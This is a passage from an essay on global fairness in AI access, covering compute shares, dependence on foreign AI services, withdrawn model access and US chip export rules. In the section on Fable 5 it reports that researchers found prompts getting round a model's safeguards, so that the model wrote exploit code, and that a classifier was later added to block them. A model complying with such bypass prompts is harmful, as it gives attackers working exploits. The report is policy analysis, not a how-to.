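| Rural schools without regular electricity | 32% |
| Rural schools without consistent internet access | 68% |
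| 10-year-olds who cannot read and understand a simple text | 89% |

ChatGPT use is much lower in poorer countries. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These percentages exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations is wider.

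Clever design can overcome some of these obstacles. Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones with weak signals. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly an extra year of learning, for about $5 per student. But children still have to be able to read the messages. The evidence is also thin in some of the most important areas, such as health care, where only 0.2% of articles about AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

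Even in its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, the World Bank expects advanced economies to gain more from AI than developing countries. AI raises potential economic growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries, so the richer group gains three times as many percentage points. The Bank attributes about two thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider adoption of AI in advanced economies, which has little to do with who trained the models.

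### Local infrastructure or remote access

These obstacles support the view that an account with a foreign AI service is not enough. If a benefit must be something a person can actually enjoy, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say, then a duty to share AI must include some of what makes it usable. They call for more investment in the infrastructure needed to run AI in different parts of the world, and want developers to work with people whom markets have served badly to create new applications.

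Supporters of local infrastructure can argue that it has advantages over remote access. Answers arrive faster from a nearby data centre. Local developers can experiment more easily if they have chips, and they learn things that help with the next project. Reliability also matters. In Mali, making a mobile app for community health workers more dependable more than doubled the chances that they completed the expected number of home visits.

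But "local infrastructure" can mean a data centre or a village power line, and the two help different people. A data centre in Freetown would do little for a school in Port Loko that had no electricity. The World Bank suggests that larger middle-income countries encourage private investment in data centres, while poorer ones balance such projects against the electricity, internet access and schooling they still lack. For a health clinic with a poor connection, a small model on a phone may be more useful than a data centre or a remote service.

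This reply to remote access therefore supports a minimum level of infrastructure based on what people need, not equal national shares of compute. A country whose villages have no power could get very little from its full share, while a well-connected country might do well with less than its share.

### What money would add

Governments or companies could also share the proceeds of AI and let people decide what to do with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for this, because they care whether people benefit, not how. They mention UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global fund for AI. They also mention a more ambitious proposal for a "Windfall Trust", which would hold part of the returns from advanced AI for everyone alive.

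Unlike access, money can help people who never use AI, including those it leaves worse off. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace, though other studies have found no effect or even an increase in outsourcing. A worker in Manila who loses a job to a chatbot gains little from being able to use it, but a payment would help with the rent. Money can also buy the electricity, phones and teachers that people need to benefit much from free AI.

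Proceeds are rival, so sharing them raises the same problem of division as carbon. Suppose a fund paid out $100 billion a year, about an eighth of what the five American companies are due to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, it would give each about $12. If it all went to the poorest tenth, who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $120, raising their incomes by at least 11%. Because the money is limited, there is a case for equal shares, but there is also a case for giving more to people in greater need.

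Under a global cap, a country could make money from its compute share. Lowland could sell its share to Upland and spend the proceeds on schools. The right to train would then be valuable even to a country that did not want to use it. Lowland's earnings would depend on how tight the cap was and how many buyers there were, and it would give up its chance to train a model for as long as the sale lasted.

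Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have doubts about relying on transfers, because foreign aid often comes with conditions that distort how countries spend it. They also think technology can sometimes reach people where institutions have failed. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a fund's payments to other countries would depend on decisions by the American and Chinese governments, or by the companies themselves, and could stop if those decisions changed.

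Money also can't buy a service that its owner won't sell, or a say in how the service works. On 18 November 2025, six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the classes continued with the new version. The new version was probably better, but a larger education budget would not have let the schools keep the old one if they had preferred it.

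## Foreign AI services that can be withdrawn

Google changed the model in the middle of the Sierra Leone trial, but the schools still had a tutor. Users of Anthropic's newest models lost access entirely on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after release, because the American government objected to foreigners using the models.

The argument against equal shares of training compute assumes that a country can keep using models that others have trained. A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the strongest models run on their developers' servers, and a developer or its government can stop the service.

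### Nineteen days without Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

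An Anthropic source said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they didn't describe. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reports an official's account that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Fortune (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, with Fable unavailable by about 10 p.m.

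Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. He also denied any connection with the company's earlier disputes with the government, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. One of those disputes was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

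Anthropic disagreed about the danger, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. These are the company's own tests of its own product. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could have got from other models the same day.

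The legal basis was doubtful too. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies generally provide remote access to AI models rather than export them, and that the regulations don't cover remote access. Anthropic obeyed anyway, so these doubts didn't help its users.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

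### Access by ownership and by invitation

Anthropic has also refused customers without any such order. Its terms already excluded customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic closed that route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese company as its majority owner would lose access to Claude, even though other firms in Singapore could still use it.

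Anthropic gave two reasons for barring Chinese-owned entities. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and companies could use Claude's output to train competing models. The first reason is about security, while the second also protects Anthropic's business. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, which encouraged Chinese companies to build their own.

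A third kind of refusal is based on the model's own risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it believed the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave access to an inner circle of 12 American technology companies and to about 40 other organisations. Britain was soon running its own tests, while European Union (EU) authorities had almost no access to the model.

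Anthropic then widened access, with the main expansion on 2 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). The day before, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join. On 12 June ENISA learned that it would not get access, but two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the government's order did not appear to settle which existing partners could keep access, so Anthropic was deciding case by case.

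Good relations with the supplier didn't guarantee access either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the preview in April and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute the model to test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company has not publicly explained why.

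On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Customers lose nothing they already have, since Anthropic's current models remain available despite the training delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers must slow down to get through a dangerous period safely. That is a respectable reason, and the pause doesn't single out foreigners. But a country that had planned around the next Claude model would have to wait for Anthropic to decide when to release it, with no say in that decision.

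### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off a customer's access to ordinary office software because of rules that neither the US government nor the customer's own government had made. A cloud-based AI assistant could be cut off in the same way.

The customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian company that owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara's staff lost access to their official email and the company data they needed for daily work, Hydrocarbon Processing (2025) reports.

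Nayara said Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the service. Its petition, under India's arbitration law, accused Microsoft of breaking their contract, according to WorldECR (2025). The court notified Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored the service in full. It said only that it was in discussions with the EU about continuity of service.

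The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had the right to stop service. According to Rediff (2025), it recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved, allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft's talks with the EU may have mattered more.

Sanctions can also cut off a single person. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body.

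| Episode | Who decided | Reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | No detailed public reason | Staff lost email and data until 30 July |
| Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | Security, and use of Claude to train rivals | No access, wherever they operate |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Risk of cyberattacks | Access by invitation only |
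| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Nobody had Fable for 19 days |
| New frontier models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Safety measures need time to keep up | No general release for now |

The causes overlap in practice. Nayara thought Microsoft had done more than the law required. Anthropic did more than the June order required when it cut off Americans, but only because it couldn't tell which users were American. The cause still matters because the remedies differ. A contract can bind a company that wants to change its policy, but it is little use when a government forbids the company to perform it. And if a model is dangerous, a country should not want a guarantee that prevents anyone from switching it off.

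### Domination when nobody interferes

No one has documented lasting damage from any of these interruptions. Fable had been out for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. One could reasonably conclude that dependence on foreign AI is a small risk, which governments should weigh against the high cost of avoiding it.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object that doesn't depend on how often suppliers cut the service. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. His standard case is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. The remedy is to give the weaker party some control over the power, because even a kinder master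 would still have it.

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extended the idea to states. Other states can dominate a people, as can private bodies such as large companies. Laborde and Ronzoni (2016), in *What is a Free State?*, likewise defend a world of states free from domination. They argue that globalisation has made states vulnerable to threats other than invasion and conquest, and they look to international institutions to protect states' ability to govern themselves.

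Suppose that Lowland's hospitals, tax office and schools all run on a model from Upland, and that the service has never failed. Lowland's finance minister wants to tax foreign AI companies. Nobody in Upland has threatened anything, but the minister worries about the hospitals and drops the tax. Upland has affected Lowland's laws in a way that a count of interruptions would miss. Dennis and colleagues worry about such pressure, and add that the leverage a recipient fears may be what makes sharing attractive to a leading state.

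European governments seem to have reasoned somewhat like this before anyone cut them off. The EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative early in June 2026, days before the order against Anthropic. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the official in charge, said Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on one company or one foreign country. The order then strengthened demand for AI sovereignty, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for it from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, of the French president's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. Brookings, an American research institute, points out that Washington had been running a programme to sell other countries its whole range of AI technology.

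The weak point in applying Pettit's theory to AI is the word "interfere". A shop that stops selling to someone does not normally interfere with them, and if every refusal to sell counted as interference, everybody would dominate everybody. Pettit does, however, count it as interference when a pharmacist refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. The reason is clear if the customer has no other pharmacy.

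A supplier of AI dominates a country only where the country badly needs the service and can't readily replace it. In 2026 a country can replace a foreign service that translates letters with V4-Pro, a free model. It may have no adequate substitute for a service that finds weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, if attackers already have something better than the free models. The argument applies to more uses of AI as hospitals and ministries come to rely on it.

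### Guarantees and other suppliers

Equal access doesn't solve this problem. If Upland offered its model to every country at the same price and on the same terms, they would all depend on it equally, and Upland could still switch it off. Something close to this happened in June, when foreign users everywhere lost access to Fable at the same time. Americans lost it too, but unlike foreign users, they elect the government that gave the order.

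A promise that the supplier can't revoke alone would help. It would need to specify when the supplier may stop the service, how much notice it must give, who settles disputes, and a penalty large enough to deter the supplier from breaking it. Nayara had part of this, with a contract and a court willing to hear its complaint quickly. But an Indian court can't lift European sanctions, so a promise that also covered cases where the law forces the supplier to stop would have to come from governments, like the guarantees that states have designed for nuclear fuel.

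Anthropic has asked for some of these protections for itself. In its June statement, the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks that it do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Such a law would make sudden cut-offs less likely for everyone. But it would be an American law, and foreign customers could not invoke it unless it gave them some standing.

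A guarantee of access can still allow withdrawal for safety reasons. Dennis and colleagues mention that governments could tie access to compliance with safety rules, which works only if someone can withdraw it from a country that breaks them. This is compatible with Pettit's theory. A state that has helped write the rules and can appeal a decision to an impartial body is in a very different position from one that loses access without warning.

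Competing suppliers offer a country protection without a treaty. "It is never a good idea to have one option," Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days after the order. If Lowland can move its hospitals to another model within a week, Upland's threat is much weaker.

But a second supplier helps only if the same government can't restrict both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A ministry that had bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI as a precaution would have found the newest models from both restricted at about the same time. Using one American and one Chinese supplier would be a better hedge against Washington, but it would expose the ministry to Beijing.

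Open weights reduce that exposure. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, which carry relatively little risk, could be an attractive back-up for some uses. He doubted that this would restrain Washington, because no other country comes close enough to the United States in data centres or chips. That seems right, so a back-up probably won't prevent a cut-off, though it gives a country an alternative after one.

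### What a model refuses to do

A country can also object to how a foreign model behaves while the service is still available. In the settlement over Fable 5, for example, Anthropic worked with the American government to train an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

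Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer in Nairobi checking her own software may therefore get the older model's answer. The 99% figure measures the benefit of the change, but Anthropic doesn't say how often harmless requests are blocked, so nobody outside the company can weigh one against the other.

The classifier may well be a sensible precaution, but what matters for self-determination is who decided on it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this change came out of talks between an American company and the American government. Anthropic has since promised that government joint research teams and earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, while Kenya's government has no comparable channel.

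This case is about computer code, where most governments want much the same thing. They disagree far more about elections, religion and disputed borders, and a developer could filter those subjects by the same method. Some governments train their own models partly for this reason. Equal prices and a promise of uninterrupted service don't give a country any influence over the filter.

### Who runs the data centres

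Many governments have responded to dependence by building data centres at home. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined who would have legal authority over them. They searched public sources for 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of investment. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024.

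For each project they looked for the operator, the company that runs the data centre or provides its cloud services. The operator matters because its home country's laws may still apply to it abroad, as the World Bank warned. International law lets a state claim authority over its companies in other countries as well as over its own territory.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
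|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, inside or outside China | 8% | 5% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | close to 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects but account for 48% of their total value, and for 56% among projects that mention AI. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the United States a possible legal claim of some kind over about 76% of world capacity.

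These numbers are rough because investment stands in for computing power, many of the projects were only plans, and information on China is scarce. The largest uncertainty comes from projects with no known operator. The 48% figure is correct if none of those operators is American, but the true figure is 84% if all of them are. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the value. Their share of the rest may be lower, since a planned national data centre with no announced operator could easily end up with a domestic one.

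A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, which Richardson and colleagues say depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. A host country could seize the building, but an operator that obeys its home government can lock customers out long before a court order can be enforced, much as Microsoft locked out Nayara.

Using a domestic operator removes that exposure but leaves others. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips used American designs, and Washington also restricts chip exports. Installed chips keep working after an export ban, so the effects are slower, but over the years some chips fail and need replacing. Without software updates from the manufacturer, the data centre can also keep running, but the operator can't fix security holes or run newer models.

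| What the country relies on | What a foreign party could do | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model on foreign servers | Switch it off | Within hours |
| A foreign operator at home | Lock customers out | Within hours or days |
| Software updates for its chips | Stop supplying them | Over months or years |
| New foreign chips | Refuse to sell them | As old chips fail or fall behind |

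If a foreign provider withdraws a closed model, a country can't restore access to it with local chips. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that hosting data and compute in France might help in negotiations with Washington, but would not stop anyone from switching off American services.

An equal national share of compute would therefore give a country less independence than it appears to. Suppose a treaty gave Lowland as many chips as Upland, but an Uplandish company ran all of Lowland's chips. Lowland could lose the use of its full share overnight. If Lowland instead had only 800 chips, its own staff to run them and a downloaded copy of V4-Pro, it could keep a hundred copies of the model working for its hospitals and ministries whatever Upland did.

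### Aircraft, medicines and card payments

Most states already depend on foreign suppliers for essential goods and services, including aircraft made by a few companies, many medicines and card payment networks. Hardly anyone thinks fairness entitles each country to an equal share of the world's jet-engine factories. Governments manage the risk by keeping stocks, buying from more than one supplier and relying on sellers' interest in continuing to sell. If these measures are enough for insulin, supporters of equal compute shares should explain why they would not be enough for AI.

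Cutting off a foreign AI service takes effect faster than cutting off a supply of goods. A country that can't buy new aircraft still has its old ones, and a warehouse of medicine can last for months, but a country that relies on a model on a foreign server loses it as soon as the service stops. Card payments can also stop at once, and some countries have built domestic payment networks partly for that reason.

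AI could also spread much more widely through a country's work. If one model marks schoolwork, reads X-rays and drafts replies to taxpayers, losing it disrupts all three at once. Few countries are in that position yet, so this risk doesn't show that countries already depend on AI more than on medicine. It is a reason to avoid relying on a single closed model before it becomes hard to leave.

The most distinctive difference between a model and an aircraft is that a model's answers contain judgements, as with the free tutor that taught its owner's version of history. A ministry would struggle to notice small slants across millions of conversations. A stockpile does not protect against such slants, but a choice of models and the ability to retrain one would help.

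The usual precautions against supply interruptions also work fairly well for AI services. Much as it stockpiles medicine, a country can keep downloaded weights and enough chips, under a domestic operator, to run essential services. The number of chips needed depends on how many patients and taxpayers there are, so India would need far more than Tuvalu. A stockpile works less well for network defence, where models become outdated quickly.

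## National limits on chips in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

A country that wants its own AI chips usually has to buy American designs. In January 2025, the US government set limits on how many each country could have. It gave about 150 countries the same limit, though their populations ranged from ten thousand to more than a billion. This is the closest any government has come to setting equal national shares of compute, although fairness was not among the stated aims.

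The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, published the limits in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The US claims legal authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, so BIS could set limits for nearly the whole world.

### Fifty thousand chips for each country

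BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked. The most restricted group was Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would normally refuse to let them buy any. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the embargoed countries in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Tuvalu, were in the middle group.

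The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), limited each country in the middle group to 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units. Each country's limit was therefore about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s.

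xAI's supercomputer Colossus started work in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. One American company thus had twice as many chips in one place as the whole of India could buy under its national limit in three years. That limit came to one H100 for every 29,000 Indians, while Tuvalu could have had about five for each inhabitant.

Fifty thousand H100s could still train a model like V4-Pro in about a week, by the rough estimate of eight million chip hours. The score also doesn't count memory, which matters a lot for running models. Nvidia's H200 has the same score as the H100 but much more memory, so a country that mainly wanted to run models could have got more from its limit by buying H200s.

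### Small orders and approved operators

The national limit covered only some of the chips a country could get.

| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit, in millions of units | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation using the small-order exemption, each year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| The country, for 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The country, if its government signed an agreement with Washington | 1,580 | 100,000 |
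| One approved national operator, by 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and didn't count against the national limit. The White House expected most orders to be this small, especially those from universities and hospitals (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Thirty separate organisations in one country could together have bought 51,000 H100s in a year this way, more than the national limit.

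An approved company based in the middle group of countries could eventually install more than six times its country's limit, and those chips didn't count against the limit. In return, the company had to meet American security standards, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and report its customers to BIS. Approval could also depend on an agreement between the two governments, and the company could lose its approval if either government withdrew from the agreement.

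Companies based in the United States or the allied countries could get a broader approval. Approved companies could put up to 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside the allied group and up to 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 in Kenya, where buyers without any approval shared a limit of 50,000. Although the national limits were equal, the compute in each country would have depended largely on which companies the US government approved and where they chose to build.

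### Closed weights and remote use

BIS also restricted exports of weights. According to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, but companies from allied countries were exempt if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally refuse licences for recipients based anywhere else.

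BIS exempted open model weights from its export controls. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved.

The control also covered models that foreigners trained on American chips. Suppose a Brazilian company had trained a closed model on 50,000 H100s for about two months, long enough to reach 10^26 calculations if each chip performed 350 trillion a second. The company would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Argentina, and BIS would normally have refused, although the company could have published them without a licence. Brazil could therefore have had enough compute to train the model without being free to decide who received it.

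But BIS barely restricted remote use. Approved operators could sell access to a model through a programming interface or rent out chips for inference. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, this would change only if the US government imposed equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States. A bank in São Paulo could use the same American model as a bank in New York, however few chips there were in Brazil. Its use would be limited by what it could pay, and it would depend on foreign servers.

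These choices fit the reasons the White House gave. Officials feared that hostile governments would use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and wanted to stop smugglers from supplying those governments with chips. They also wanted to keep the most advanced training "at home" while making sure "the world's AI runs on American rails". In the rule, BIS acknowledged that AI could improve health care, education and food supplies around the world. Selling access would spread some of those benefits without spreading the ability to build the models.

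### What the complaints show

Governments in the middle group objected to the rule, though it gave them little to complain about if they wanted only what models can do for them. On the day it was announced, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the allied group, and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle one.

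Nvidia said the rule would squander America's technological lead. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned in February 2025 that countries unsure of their supply of American technology would turn to China.

Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft builds data centres abroad, so their complaints are poor evidence about what countries value. The European Commission's complaint is more informative. People in Warsaw would have kept their access to ChatGPT under the rule, so the Commission must have wanted something else from the chips. It may have wanted investment, faster and more private services, the ability to train European models, or simply equal treatment for all EU members, but the complaint doesn't show which mattered most.

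The Commission wanted Poland to be able to buy chips freely, as Germany could. It did not propose that Poland, India and the United States should all have the same amount. A country can object to a foreign government limiting its compute without believing that everyone is entitled to an equal share.

### Withdrawal and what came next

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Only the last reason concerned those countries, and it was about their standing rather than any use of AI they would have missed.

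BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule but left it legally in effect for another eighteen months. In May 2026, Congress's audit office confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in effect. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

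This caused confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said these subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences, "very likely at scale". On 31 May, BIS issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed licences for such sales, but it let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

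Meanwhile, the administration had begun promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an order that calls for the world to adopt American AI to secure "our continued technological dominance". The programme that followed in October, described in Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, offers other countries the parts of an AI system in "full-stack" packages. A country that buys a package may get more compute than the old limit would have allowed, but it also becomes more dependent on American suppliers.

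In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first countries to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The signatories promise to cooperate, but the declaration doesn't entitle any of them to a given number of chips.

BIS also changed its policy towards China in January 2026, announcing in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would judge applications to sell certain chips there case by case instead of normally refusing them. One condition in the Federal Register text, unlike the old national limits, caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

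BIS formally abolished the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule sets no national limits on chip quantities, and it drops the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It has two main restrictions.

- **Remote compute.** Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
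- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a year earlier. The exemption for American companies also lets an American cloud company bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

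In 2025 BIS limited how many chips each country could buy but did not restrict remote inference. By December 2026 it no longer set fixed quantities for countries, but it was restricting remote compute for companies based in China, for both training and running models. American officials had evidently concluded that controlling where chips are does little to stop a rival from using them.

### Why a rival's share matters

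The condition on sales to China limits China's supply of a chip to half of what American customers get. If American customers buy more, China may buy more too. Officials would have little reason to set the limit this way unless they cared about the gap between the two countries as well as how much China had.

Equal shares of compute can still be worthwhile when models are easy to copy, if gaps between countries matter. In a military, cyber or commercial contest, the value of a country's AI depends on how it compares with its rivals' AI. A better model helps Lowland's network defenders, but if Upland's hackers get the same model, Lowland may be no safer than before. Copying can make everyone more capable and still leave the weaker side just as likely to lose.

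Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) described the general pattern in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods*. Taking some of a good from the best-off usually doesn't help anyone else. But if the good is positional, it can help others even if they receive nothing, because what they already have becomes worth more. Lowland would therefore have a reason to want Upland to have fewer chips, even if Lowland got none of them.

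Rivals with access to the same model are evenly matched only if each can run it equally often. Suppose Upland and Lowland both use a program with 10,000 parts, any of which might contain a security flaw, and one copy of the model can check one part a day. Upland, with 10,000 copies, can check the whole program in a day. Lowland has 100 copies and needs 100 days, so Upland's hackers could know about a flaw for more than three months before Lowland's defenders found it.

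Now suppose both countries get a hundred times as many copies. The ratio between them stays the same, but Upland finishes in about a quarter of an hour and Lowland in a day. Lowland's period of danger shrinks from 99 days to less than one, because the program has a limited number of parts to check. When a task can be finished, having enough compute may protect a country almost as well as having an equal amount. Lowland would still lose any contest in which the faster side wins everything, such as a race to file a patent or react to a missile.

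### Equal between whom

India and Pakistan were both in the middle group, so each had a national limit of 50,000 H100s. A Pakistani general would have had reason to like this, because Pakistan's military rival had the same limit. An Indian health minister would have had reason to object, because India has almost six times as many patients. If the limits had been proportional to population, the general would have had reason to object instead. Equal national limits make sense for military rivals, but for medicine it would be fairer to set limits per person or, better still, by need.

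Equal shares for every country wouldn't necessarily leave rivals level either. If Upland had four allies and Lowland had none, Upland's side would have five shares against Lowland's one. Countries with no serious enemies would also receive compute that the positional argument doesn't justify giving them. The argument better supports limiting the gap between particular rivals, as naval treaties once did with battleships, than giving all 193 UN members the same amount.

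A country that is ahead can also use the argument to defend its lead. The White House wanted to stop countries of concern from undermining American "leadership", which is an aim about relative position. If relative strength matters, the United States has as much reason to keep its lead as China has to end it. The argument supports equality only with the added premise that neither side is entitled to be stronger, and governments that distrust a rival's intentions will reject that premise. They might still accept a cap that lowered both sides' totals, since each could then spend less without falling further behind.

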